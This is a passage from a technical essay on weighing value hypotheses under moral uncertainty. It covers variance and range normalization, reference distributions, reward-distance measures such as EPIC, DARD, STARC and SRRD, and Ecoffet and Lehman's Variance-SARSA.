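Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a different way to exclude options that nobody would choose. They would measure variance only over the Pareto frontier, the options for which no alternative is better under one hypothesis and at least as good under all the others. In their example, Abdullah is choosing which grant application to fund. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

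| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that the rat project is not a serious contender and should have no effect on the choice among the other three options. Under narrow variance normalization, however, it can change which of them wins. With equal credences, disease eradication wins if the rat project is left out. Including the rat project raises the standard deviation of the all-species theory from 4.1 to 28.4, and cash transfers win instead. Restricting the variance to the frontier removes this effect, but the frontier depends on which hypotheses are considered. If Abdullah gave a one-in-a-million credence to a theory that ranked the rat project first, the project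 would join the frontier and count as much as any other option, whereas the random-dictator lottery would give it a probability of one in a million.

### Anchoring to the agent's actual situation

Other comments on Armstrong's post proposed dropping the distribution over policies. One suggestion was to make a dollar worth the same under every hypothesis. If a dollar would save a five-thousandth of a life under one hypothesis and protect three square metres of wetland under another, those two amounts would count equally. The commenter argued that the agent's behaviour would then no longer depend on remote possibilities, since real decisions mostly concern small changes to the status quo.

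The main difficulty arises when money hardly matters under a hypothesis. The divisor is then close to zero, so everything else that matters under that hypothesis gets an enormous weight. The commenter proposed replacing the dollar with a broad basket, such as a small fraction of everything the agent owns. Armstrong objected that the value of a dollar reflects only local properties of a utility function, so two functions that are close to each other can get very different weights.

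The same commenter preferred another rule, if it could be made to work, which sets the distance between each hypothesis's best policy and the policy the agent actually follows equal to 1. The weights and the policy then depend on each other, so one has to find a pair that is consistent. The commenter sketched proofs that such a pair exists and is unique, but later withdrew the uniqueness proof and the original motivation because both contained a sign error. When the agent serves a hypothesis better, the agent's policy is closer to that hypothesis's best policy, so the hypothesis's divisor is smaller and its weight larger. Both arguments had relied on the weight becoming smaller.

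Suppose two hypotheses are equally credible, and utility under each is proportional to the share of the agent's budget that hypothesis receives. If the first receives 60%, its distance from its best policy is 0.4 and the second's is 0.6. Their weights are then 1/0.4 = 2.5 and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, so the agent gives the first more, which raises its weight further, until it has the whole budget. An even split is consistent with the weights, but so is giving the whole budget to either hypothesis.

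The commenter found the same error in the one-dollar proposal. When less money goes to a hypothesis, an extra dollar adds more utility under it, so rescaling its utility function to give that dollar a fixed value lowers the hypothesis's weight. Suppose utility under each hypothesis is the logarithm of the money spent on it, the credences are 60% and 40%, and the agent recalculates the value of a dollar after every reallocation. Starting from an even split, the first hypothesis's share rises to 60%, then 69%, then 77%, and exceeds 98% after ten rounds. If the agent sets the scale only once, at the even split, the share stops at 60%. The commenter still thought the proposal sane for learning someone's values but not for moral uncertainty.

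The sign reverses if one measures how far each hypothesis is above some fixed starting point instead of how far it is below its best policy. A hypothesis that does well then loses weight, and the budget settles at an even split. The commenter noticed that this leads to the Nash bargaining solution but found it less appealing. With credences included, that solution chooses the option with the largest product of gains over the starting point, each raised to the power of the credence in its hypothesis. Rescaling a utility function multiplies all the products by the same number, so the utility functions don't need to be normalized. The solution does require a starting point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the random-dictator lottery, the lowest value available to each theory, and doing nothing.

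Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the bargaining solution depends on how much the agent decides at once. Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The stakes are high for utilitarianism only in the donation, and for common-sense morality only in the killing. If Jenny treats the choices separately, the bargaining solution is to flip a coin for each. If she chooses a policy for both, the solution is to let the two die and donate to reducing extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice where its stakes are high. Maximizing a normalized sum over policies produces the same compromise. With fixed divisors, it does so even if she makes the decisions one at a time, as long as each theory's values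 are additive across the two decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the normalized-sum approach.

### Armstrong's verdict on range

Armstrong compares five rules by whether they give a utility function and its negative the same scale, whether adding a duplicate policy changes the scale, and whether subdividing an event into irrelevant cases changes it. Mean absolute deviation from the median, which he leaves out, behaves like the other two averages.

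| Rule | Same scale for u and −u | Unaffected by duplicates | Unaffected by irrelevant subdivision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes |
| Standard deviation | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | Yes | No | No |

He concludes that range, the "dumbest" rule, has the best formal properties. He also says the joint work failed in a sense, because no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. He still leans toward max-mean. Dhillon and Mertens's axioms independently support range.

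The properties in the table are necessary for a rule that doesn't depend on how one describes the agent's choices, but range isn't the only measure that has them. The distance between any two fixed policies, such as keeping a dollar and giving it away, also has all three. The properties also don't determine whether hypotheses get equal influence, and Sophie's case raised the objection that range doesn't give them equal influence.

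Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, considers hypotheses that assign the same list of values to the policies in different orders. An agent unsure which hypothesis is right can regard itself as having a single utility function and being unsure which policy leads to which result. This is ordinary uncertainty about facts, so the agent should weight the hypotheses by credence. Every rule in the table gives the same weighting when the policies are equally probable, so the choice of rule makes no difference in that case. Armstrong's argument assumes that two hypotheses with the same list of values have the same amount at stake, which MacAskill and colleagues deny.

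Measuring range over policies changes the result in Sophie's case. Range normalization over outcomes implied that she should let her family die, because the utilitarian scale included gains and losses of ten billion lives. Armstrong points out in a comment that range over policies uses the expected utility of the best and worst policies, not the best and worst conceivable outcomes. Suppose Sophie will face twenty occasions like the murderer's visit and each lie saves four lives. The utilitarian range over her policies is then 80 lives. With 99% credence in utilitarianism, always lying gains 0.99 on the utilitarian scale and loses 0.01 on the rival theory's, so she should lie.

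Under variance normalization over the same policies, she should never lie. Her absolutist theory assigns 1 to a policy with no lies and 0 to all the others. Only about one policy in a million has no lies, so the theory's standard deviation is about 1/1,024, and dividing by it gives honesty a value of 1,024. Weighted by her 1% credence, that is 10.2, against 8.9 for the 80 lives. Simplicity weights reverse the result. If "never lie" and "always lie" each get a quarter of the probability and the rest is spread equally over all the policies, lying comes out far ahead.

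Normalizing by range still fails if the agent could cause a catastrophe. If one of Sophie's policies would kill ten billion people, the utilitarian range grows to about ten billion, the 80 lives get almost no weight, and she must tell the truth again. Variance over equally probable policies doesn't help, since it gives the 80 lives a weight of less than a hundred-thousandth. Measuring spread over the random-dictator lottery does help, provided that the lottery excludes the catastrophic policy. Absolutism about lying is indifferent between all honest policies, so if the catastrophic policy is honest, random tie-breaking might select it. To prevent this, the lottery would have to break ties in favor of an honest policy that is also good under utilitarianism.

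Range is also hard to estimate from a sample. Even the town has more policies than any computer could enumerate, and another commenter on Armstrong's post remarked that a usable rule should be easy to estimate from a sample, which probably favours some kind of variance. A thousand random policies would give the drought hypothesis's standard deviation to within a few percent, but the gap between the best and worst policies in that sample would be about 0.16, roughly a third of the true range of 0.5. To find the range, the agent has to search for the best and worst policies under each hypothesis.

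## Training data, uniform and reachable states as the reference

An agent with too many policies to list can measure each utility function's spread over outcomes instead, but it still has to choose a probability distribution over them. It could use the outcomes in its training data, give every conceivable outcome the same probability, or count only the outcomes it could bring about, and these choices can lead to opposite decisions.

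### Five outcomes

Suppose an agent is unsure between two value hypotheses, P and F, which give these values to five outcomes:

| Outcome | P | F |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0 | 0 |
| o2 | 2 | 0 |
| o3 | 0 | 4 |
| o4 | 2 | 4 |
| o5 | 100 | 2 |

The agent's training data contain o1 to o4 equally often and never contain o5. On these data, P has a standard deviation of 1 and F has one of 2. After normalization, o2 leads o3 by 2 under P, and o3 leads o2 by 2 under F. An agent choosing between the two should therefore choose o2 if its credence in P is above 50%.

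If the reference distribution gives o5 a probability of e and divides the rest equally among the other four outcomes, the standard deviation of F hardly changes, because o5 has exactly the mean value under F. The standard deviation of P becomes √((1 − e)(1 + 9,801e)), where 9,801 is the square of the 99-point difference under P between o5 and the average of the other outcomes. When e is 0.001, the standard deviation of P is 3.28, so the divisor is more than three times what it is when e is 0. The last two columns give the credence in P above which the agent should choose as described.

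| Probability of o5 | Standard deviation of P | Standard deviation of F | o2 over o3 | o5 over o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training data) | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.28 | 2.00 | 77% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 1.99 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.2 (uniform) | 39.6 | 1.79 | 98% | 31% |

With the training data as the reference, P and F have equal influence on the ordinary choice between o2 and o3, but a 1% credence in P is enough to make the agent choose o5 whenever it can. A uniform reference raises that threshold to 31% but leaves P with almost no influence on the ordinary choice. No value of e avoids this trade-off. Expressed as odds (the credence in P divided by the credence in F), the threshold in the o2 column is always 100 times the threshold in the o5 column, because the same pair of divisors applies to both choices.

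When the reference is a data set, the agent's choice can also depend on which records happen to be sampled. Suppose o5 has a probability of one in a thousand and the agent measures spread on 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that o5 is missing from the records, in which case the agent needs a credence of 50% in P to choose o2 over o3. There is a 37% chance that o5 appears once, which raises the required credence to 77%, and an 18% chance that it appears twice, which raises it to 82%.

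### A limit set by rarity

Variance normalization limits how far any outcome can lie from the mean, and the limit depends only on the outcome's probability under the reference distribution. Let an outcome with probability e lie at a distance d from the mean. Deviations from the mean cancel out, so the other outcomes must lie on average e·d/(1 − e) on the opposite side. The outcome itself contributes e·d² to the variance. The others contribute least when they all have the same value, and then they add (1 − e)·(e·d/(1 − e))². The two contributions sum to e·d²/(1 − e), so

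d/σ ≤ √((1 − e)/e),

where σ is the standard deviation. An outcome with a probability of 0.2 can be at most 2 standard deviations from the mean, and one with a probability of 0.001 can be at most 31.6.

In the example, o5 is already close to these limits, at 1.9995 and 30.1 standard deviations, so raising its value under P from 100 to a million barely affects the choice between o5 and o3. The credence in P needed to choose o5 is still 31% with the uniform reference and about 3% with e = 0.001. This credence now depends on how rare o5 is under the reference, and hardly at all on the size of the stakes. The increase does affect the ordinary choice between o2 and o3. With the uniform reference, the agent would now need more than 99.999% credence in P to choose o2.

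If o5 has no probability under the reference, its normalized value has no limit. Raising its value from 100 to a million lowers the credence needed to choose it from 1% to one in a million. This is a serious weakness of training data as a reference, because an optimizer looks for the outcome with the highest total, and that can be an outcome the data doesn't cover. A utility function learned from the data may also be wrong about such an outcome. The value of 100 could be an extrapolation error, and the agent would still choose o5.

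A uniform distribution over finitely many outcomes gives each one some probability, which limits how many standard deviations its utility can be from the mean. With n outcomes the limit is √(n − 1), or about 1,000 for a million outcomes. A hypothesis with a credence of just over 0.1% could then outweigh a loss of one standard deviation under its rival.

The uniform distribution also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, as it does with policies. If o5 is split into ten variants of equal value, they make up 10 of the 14 outcomes, and the credence in P needed to choose o5 over o3 rises from 31% to 46%. If each of the other four outcomes is split into ten variants instead, the figure falls to 13%. An infinite set of separate outcomes has no uniform distribution, and other distributions may give an infinite variance.

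One compromise is to mix the two references. With 99% of the probability on the training data and 1% spread evenly over all five outcomes, o5 has a probability of 0.002, so it can lie at most 22 standard deviations from the mean. In general, if a share w of the reference is uniform over n outcomes, no outcome can lie more than √(n/w) standard deviations from the mean. The designer still has to choose w, which in the example means choosing a row between those in the table.

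### Reachable states and the agent's power

A state is reachable if at least one policy open to the agent can bring it about. Using the reachable states as the reference excludes physically impossible outcomes, which can't affect any choice, and includes every outcome an optimizer could find. The limit set by rarity therefore holds for everything the agent could do, provided the reference gives each reachable state some probability.

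However, the set of reachable states grows with the agent's power. Suppose the agent in the example cannot bring about o5 at first, and its reference is uniform over the outcomes it can bring about. With 60% credence in P, it chooses o2 over o3. If it then becomes able to bring about o5, it switches to o3 whenever those two are the only options, even though neither the options nor its credences have changed.

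This happens whenever value keeps growing with resources under one hypothesis and levels off under its rival. Suppose the linear hypothesis sets value equal to the amount of resources the agent controls, and the logarithmic hypothesis sets it equal to the natural logarithm of that amount. If the agent can reach any amount from 0 to B with equal probability, value has a standard deviation of 0.29·B under the linear hypothesis. Under the logarithmic hypothesis, the standard deviation is exactly 1 for every B, because multiplying all the amounts by a constant only adds a constant to their logarithms.

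In a small decision, one option might be better by 1 under the linear hypothesis and the other better by 0.1 under the logarithmic hypothesis. The agent should choose the first option if its credence in the linear hypothesis is above 22% when B is 10, 97% when B is 1,000, and 99.997% when B is a million. As the agent gains power, it therefore gives less weight in everyday decisions to the linear hypothesis, under which power is most valuable.

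Many people would object that an agent's values should not depend on its abilities. Suppose two people differ only in that one is much more capable. An AI system that learned its objective from each of them and normalized by what each could achieve would end up with two different objectives. It is also unclear whether the reference should be what the person herself, a typical person, or the most capable person alive could do, and each choice would give the hypotheses different weights.

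The best reply is that the spread over reachable states is meant to measure how much depends on the agent's choice under each hypothesis, and this does vary with the agent's capability. Someone about to program a powerful machine faces a decision with enormous consequences, and a measure that left them out would understate the stakes.

This reply justifies counting the consequences in a single decision about which hypothesis the agent should serve. It is less convincing for the many small decisions that follow, because the same divisor applies to them even though little is at stake. A defender can point to the deal between Tom and Eve, since the hypothesis loses influence over small matters but keeps it over large ones. That helps the hypothesis only if large matters come up. In the example, an agent that could in principle bring about o5 but never gets the chance will act on F in nearly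 every dispute, even if its credence in P is 90%.

Fixing the set of reachable states at one starting time, as with policies, keeps the weights from changing. But the agent's abilities at that time permanently determine its weights, and an agent that could foresee its later growth would still have to include the states it could reach later.

### What reward distances show

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have run experiments that vary the reference distribution, though for a different purpose. They wanted to measure how close a learned reward function is to the true one without having to train an agent on it. Two reward functions can differ in scale without differing in meaning, so the researchers had to normalize them first.

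A reward function here gives a number to each transition, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. An agent maximizes its return, the sum of its rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They compute it in two steps.

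The first step removes a kind of difference that never affects which policy is best. Choose any function Φ of states, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward. Over a whole sequence of transitions these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on where the agent started. To remove such additions, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

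where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. Any term that Φ adds to R(s, a, s′) also appears in the averages with the opposite sign. The result, called the canonical reward, is therefore the same for every choice of Φ.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, a probability distribution over transitions that serves as the reference. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. This step is variance normalization, because the distance equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards after each is shifted to mean 0 and scaled to standard deviation 1.

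The five outcomes show how much the choice of reference distribution matters. The next table compares P with two flawed copies. One rates o5 at −100 instead of 100, and the other swaps the values 0 and 2 among o1 to o4 but leaves o5 unchanged. The canonical step has no effect here because the agent makes only one choice.

| Flawed copy of P | Distance on training data | Distance if o5 has probability 0.001 | Distance on uniform reference |
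|---|---|---|---|
| o5 rated −100 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| o1 to o4 exchanged | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The copy that scores a triumph as a disaster is identical to P on the training data. Under the uniform reference, o5 accounts for nearly all of the variance, so the copy that scores every ordinary outcome wrongly is almost identical to P.

### Tests that vary the coverage

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze, in which a point has to travel around a wall to reach a goal. They used three coverage distributions, which came from a random policy, an expert policy that goes straight to the goal, and a mixture that switches between the two policies with 5% probability at each step.

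They compared the true reward with four learned rewards and one, Mirage, that they built to defeat the method. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, on the opposite side of the wall from the agent, where it gives more reward than the goal does. They also trained new policies on each reward and measured their average return under the true reward. Policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2.

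| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

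The choice of coverage distribution made little difference for the four learned rewards. Each distance changed by less than a factor of two, and the ranking stayed the same. Mirage behaved like o5. Under the random policy, it seemed closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did. Under the expert policy, its distance was no larger than the estimation noise from comparing the true reward with itself. But policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only the mixture made the flaw visible, because it often gets around the wall and then wanders.

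The learned rewards' errors occurred on ordinary transitions, so they showed up under any reasonable reference. Mirage was wrong in one rare place, so its result depended on whether the reference included that place. Because an optimizer tends to end up in places like that one, the four learned rewards are weak evidence that the reference doesn't matter. The experiments also report only correlations, which don't show how much the divisors changed from one coverage to the next, and a change in the divisors would alter the balance between two hypotheses.

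Measuring spread over whole episodes instead of single transitions made the results depend more on the policy. Gleave and colleagues tested an alternative to EPIC that correlates the total returns of episodes. With the random policy, the state-only reward was 22 times as far from the true reward as the preference-based one, but with the expert policy it was only about 1.5 times as far. For EPIC, the ratios were 8 and 5.

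Gleave and colleagues also tried deliberately bad distributions. One drew each state and next state independently, producing transitions such as jumping through a wall. Another confined the point to a tiny region that didn't contain the goal. EPIC's ranking of the rewards changed under only one of the bad distributions, while the ranking based on episode returns changed under all of them. They advise covering plausible transitions broadly. A distribution limited to the expert's path is too narrow, and one that includes impossible jumps wastes probability on them.

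### What the coverage has to contain

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, and let R₁ and R₂ be two rewards. Measured by R₁, following the best policy for R₂ costs at most

16·K·‖R₁‖·D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ is a measure of the overall size of R₁. K depends on the coverage. It has to be large enough that K times a transition's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability at any time step under either of the two best policies.

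If one of these policies is certain to make a transition at some step, and the transition has probability e under the coverage distribution, K must be at least 1/e. In the five-outcome example, a policy that leads to o5 requires K to be at least 5 with the uniform reference and 1,000 with e = 0.001. The limit on standard deviations grows with 1/√e and the limit on regret with 1/e, so both are weaker when an outcome is rare. If the data do not contain o5, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no limit.

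The theorem's bound is usually too loose to be useful in practice. For a uniform coverage distribution, K is at most the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. A grid of 100 squares with four moves has 40,000 such combinations. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ‖R₁‖·D is then 64 million, so if all rewards are of similar size, the bound is informative only for distances below roughly three in a million. Covering only the 400 or so moves that are physically possible makes K about 100 times smaller, which gives a precise version of the argument for using reachable states.

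### Removing impossible transitions

EPIC's averages include transitions that cannot happen, such as jumps from one corner of a grid to the other. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to draw the next states. It replaces each reward by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The second step is the same as in EPIC.

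The last term still pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, and the agent may have no way to get from one to the other. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) construct a three-state environment in which the agent moves in a loop whatever it does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition but differ on the impossible ones. Every policy is equally good under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. They add that Wulfe and colleagues did not prove any limit on regret for DARD.

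They also show that the size of the reward function is the wrong scale for judging regret. A loss of 1 is minor if the agent could have gained 1,000, but severe if the best and worst policies are only 1.01 apart. They therefore measure regret against the range of returns. A reward function can be very large even though returns barely differ between policies, if its large values are on transitions that the agent cannot influence. For this reason, EPIC gives no limit on regret as a fraction of the range, in any environment.

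Suppose o5 is impossible in the agent's environment but has a probability of 0.2 under the coverage distribution. The distance between P and its second flawed copy is then only 0.02, but an agent that maximized the copy would choose o1 or o3, the worst available outcomes according to P, so its regret would be the whole range.

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that avoids the problem. They compute these in three steps.

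1. Replace the reward by a canonical version, which must be the same for any two rewards that differ only in ways that can't affect how policies rank. Besides potentials, this covers changes to the rewards of particular next states that leave the average reward of each action unchanged. One method is to take a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where S′ is the next state in the actual environment and V(s) is the policy's expected return from s.
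2. Divide the result by a measure of its size. The root of the sum of squares is one option, and the range over policies is another.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The STARC paper assumes finitely many states and actions and removes any unreachable states. It proves two theorems about every STARC distance between two rewards. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that the second reward ranks at least as high as its current one. By the first theorem, the switch loses, under the first reward, at most a constant times the distance times the range of expected returns under that reward. By the second, for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least a smaller positive constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with these two properties agrees with STARC distances up to constant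 factors.

The guarantee is stronger than EPIC's, but it holds for one environment at a time. If the agent moves to an environment where new states are reachable, the old distance doesn't cover them. For variance normalization, the theorems imply that once the canonical step has removed what the agent can't affect, the choice of divisor changes the distance by at most a constant factor. That is less reassuring for an agent that has to weigh hypotheses against each other, since a constant factor can change which policy it prefers when the hypotheses nearly balance each other out. The agent also needs the scale mostly when the hypotheses are far apart, because if the distance between two of them is small, the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other and the weights hardly matter.

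Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards on random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, using 49,152 pairs. They recorded how closely each distance correlated with the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance that, like EPIC and DARD, divides by the root of the sum of squares.

The divisor also mattered. Replacing squares with absolute values, which gives less weight to extreme values, raised the STARC figure slightly, to 0.873. The largest effect came from combining EPIC's canonical step with a divisor based only on the largest reward, weighted by how likely each transition is, and a distance based only on the largest difference. This combination lowered the correlation with regret from 0.778 to 0.052.

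In one test relevant to the choice between uniform and reachable references, a simplified canonical step removed potentials but not the other irrelevant differences. It did as well as the full step only with a norm that weights each transition by its probability in the environment. Skalse and colleagues suggest that these weights remove impossible transitions and shrink very unlikely ones. The test supports leaving impossible transitions out of the reference, but its environments are small and random and contain nothing like Mirage.

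In a larger environment one can only estimate the distance from a sample. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm with continuous states. The distance between the arm's standard reward and a version changed only by a potential should be 0, but they estimated it at 0.90. The estimated distance from the standard reward was 1.26 for a reward that added a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the standard reward's negative. These estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to summing absolute differences, which turns all the noise into extra distance.

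### Sparse samples

The coverage distribution may include transitions that are missing from the data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured how this affects EPIC in a small test with eight states and one action. They gave every transition a reward of 1 and then added a random potential, so the canonical reward should have been the same every time. Over 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of EPIC's canonical reward for one transition was 0 when the sample contained all the transitions, 2.84 when about 33% were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

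The error comes from how one estimates EPIC's averages. The formula divides a sum of rewards by the full number of states, even though transitions missing from the data add nothing to the sum. On a grid where an agent can move only to neighbouring squares, nearly all transitions between states are missing no matter how long one collects data.

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), which takes most of its averages over states that follow one another in the sample. These averages alone would leave some of the potential in the reward, so they add four more whose leftover potential terms cancel it, giving the canonical reward eight terms instead of EPIC's four. They prove that as the SRRD distance between two rewards goes to zero, so does the regret between the policies those rewards induce.

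Another of their theorems compares how much of the potential remains in each method when transitions are missing. If M is the largest value of the potential and Z the largest reward, the upper bounds on the relative error are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. They define the relative error as the leftover potential divided by the largest value that the canonical reward could take. That value grows with the number of terms in the formula, so a longer formula gets a smaller upper bound partly by definition, which makes the comparison less informative. The theorem also assumes that hardly any of the transitions that follow the environment's own dynamics are missing.

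The experiments are better evidence. On a 20-by-20 grid and in a task where a ball avoids moving obstacles, the researchers sampled two versions of the same reward that differed only by a potential, so the correct distance was 0. They varied the number of recorded episodes from 1 to 2,000. SRRD approached 0 with fewer episodes than DARD, and DARD generally needed fewer than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample always covered less than 10% of the theoretical transitions, and EPIC did little better than a correlation without the canonical step.

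They also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a reward function, in seven settings that included video games, robot tasks and hospital records. Across 28 comparisons, covering four kinds of reward in each setting, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. For one kind of reward in a simulated drone battle, SRRD identified the correct agent 78% of the time, against 64% for EPIC and 65% for DARD. In most cases the gap was only a few percentage points. It was largest when the researchers had deliberately added potentials, which SRRD is designed to remove.

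SRRD makes better use of the transitions in the sample, but it cannot recover the reward of a transition that the sample doesn't contain. An agent that used SRRD to normalize Mirage on the expert's data would still find nothing wrong with Mirage.

Another line of work scales rewards by behaviour instead of by spread. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards inferred from an expert in one environment and used in another. It assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often, but not always, with a temperature that sets how random the choices are. Measuring rewards in units of this temperature gives them a scale without a reference distribution. If the expert nearly always picks the better of two actions, the difference in reward between them must be large in these units.

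This scale makes rewards comparable only if we treat a unit of randomness as equal across experts, and it does not determine other features of the reward. Many rewards produce the same behaviour, so Hao and colleagues select one by choosing an anchor policy and specifying its average reward in each state.

The method's theoretical guarantee also depends on coverage. Its error bounds contain the ratio between how often the best policy in the new environment visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. These ratios play the same role as K in EPIC's theorem. If the policy visits a pair that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite and the proof gives no guarantee.

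## Measuring spread under the agent's own behaviour

If a reference distribution omits states that the agent visits, it gives no guarantee about what happens in them. One remedy is to measure each utility function's spread on the states that the agent's own policy visits, as Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman did in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Their agents are tiny by current standards, but the paper provides an algorithm, a derivation and experiments for variance voting over many steps.

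### Variance-SARSA

In their setting, each moral theory i has a credence Cᵢ and assigns a choice-worthiness Wᵢ(s, a, s′) to every transition from state s to state s′ through action a. Their algorithm, Variance-SARSA, works as follows.

1. For each theory, estimate Qᵢ(s, a), the total choice-worthiness of taking action a in state s and then following the agent's current policy.
2. In each state, compute the mean μᵢ(s) and the variance of Qᵢ(s, a) across the available actions, counting every action equally.
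3. Average that variance over the states that the current policy visits. The result is σᵢ².
4. Turn each value into a vote, (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε). The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent everywhere.
5. Multiply each vote by Cᵢ, add up the votes for each action, and take the action with the highest total.

This is a broad rule in which the agent's behaviour determines the probability of each decision. Ecoffet and Lehman add up any theories that share a unit before normalizing, as MacAskill recommended in his 2014 thesis. MacAskill and colleagues later rejected that order.

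The conference slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* give an example in which an agent can do nothing or flip a switch. A theory with 20% credence gives these actions the values 1 and −2, and a theory with 80% credence gives them 0 and 1. The theories' variances, averaged over states, are 4 and 1, so the divisors are 2 and 1. The votes for flipping the switch are −0.75 and 0.5, or −0.15 and 0.4 after weighting by credence, so the agent flips it. The standard deviations in this state alone are 1.5 and 0.5. Both divisors are larger because they also reflect other states, where the variance is higher on average.

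SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) is a standard learning method. It moves each estimate Qᵢ(s, a) towards Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ·Qᵢ(s′, a′), where γᵢ is the discount factor and a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning, a more common method, instead uses the best next action according to theory i. Researchers call this an illusion of control, because the other theories may prevent the agent from taking that action.

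Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate the illusion with a guard who protects a large man. Pushing the man in front of a runaway trolley would save several people, but the agent must first lie to the guard. The utilitarian theory counts only the people harmed. The deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, assigns a small penalty to the lie and a large one to the push. Under Q-learning, the utilitarian value of lying includes the lives that the push would save, even if the deontological vote will block the push. The agent often lied and then left the man alone, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. With Variance-SARSA this happened only rarely, because training was imperfect.

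### The voting budget behind the formula

Ecoffet and Lehman derive their variance from their other method, Nash voting. Every theory gets the same budget, and at each step its own learning agent spends some of it on votes for or against each action. The main agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The voters can vote tactically, for example by putting their whole budget behind a trivial preference.

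To rule out tactical voting, suppose that each theory's votes must represent its real preferences by taking the form (Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s)) / αᵢ, where the theory chooses only the shift βᵢ(s) and the scale αᵢ. Suppose also that a vote of v uses v² of the budget, and that an episode has n steps with k actions each and a budget of n·k.

The shift changes every vote in a state by the same amount, so it can't affect which action wins. The best shift is therefore the one that uses the least of the budget, which is the mean μᵢ(s). Reducing αᵢ until the votes use up the budget then makes them as strong as possible. This happens when αᵢ² equals the variance across actions, averaged over the n steps, so αᵢ is the divisor in Variance-SARSA.

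For example, suppose there are two steps with two actions each, and the gap between the actions is 2 in one step and 6 in the other. The variances are 1 and 9, and their average is 5. Dividing by √5 gives votes of ±0.45 in the low-stakes step and ±1.34 in the high-stakes one. The squared votes sum to 0.4 in the first step and 3.6 in the second, which together use up the budget of 4.

This result depends on the cost being squared. If a vote cost its absolute value, the divisor would be the mean absolute deviation from the median. The budget argument, like the argument from distances, therefore needs a separate reason for squaring. Ecoffet and Lehman used absolute costs in their main Nash voting experiments because training with squared costs was less stable, so the two methods they compare differ in the cost of votes as well as in whether tactical voting is possible.

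The derivation also assumes a fixed sequence of states, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplification, but the votes determine which states come next. The assumption also hides a problem with episodes that contain only one decision. In that case n is 1, and the budget argument yields the standard deviation of that decision alone. Under this narrow rule, the theory with more credence always wins a choice between two options. Variance-SARSA avoids this by averaging over many episodes with different stakes, and that average has to be justified by the arguments for broad rules.

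### The trolley experiments

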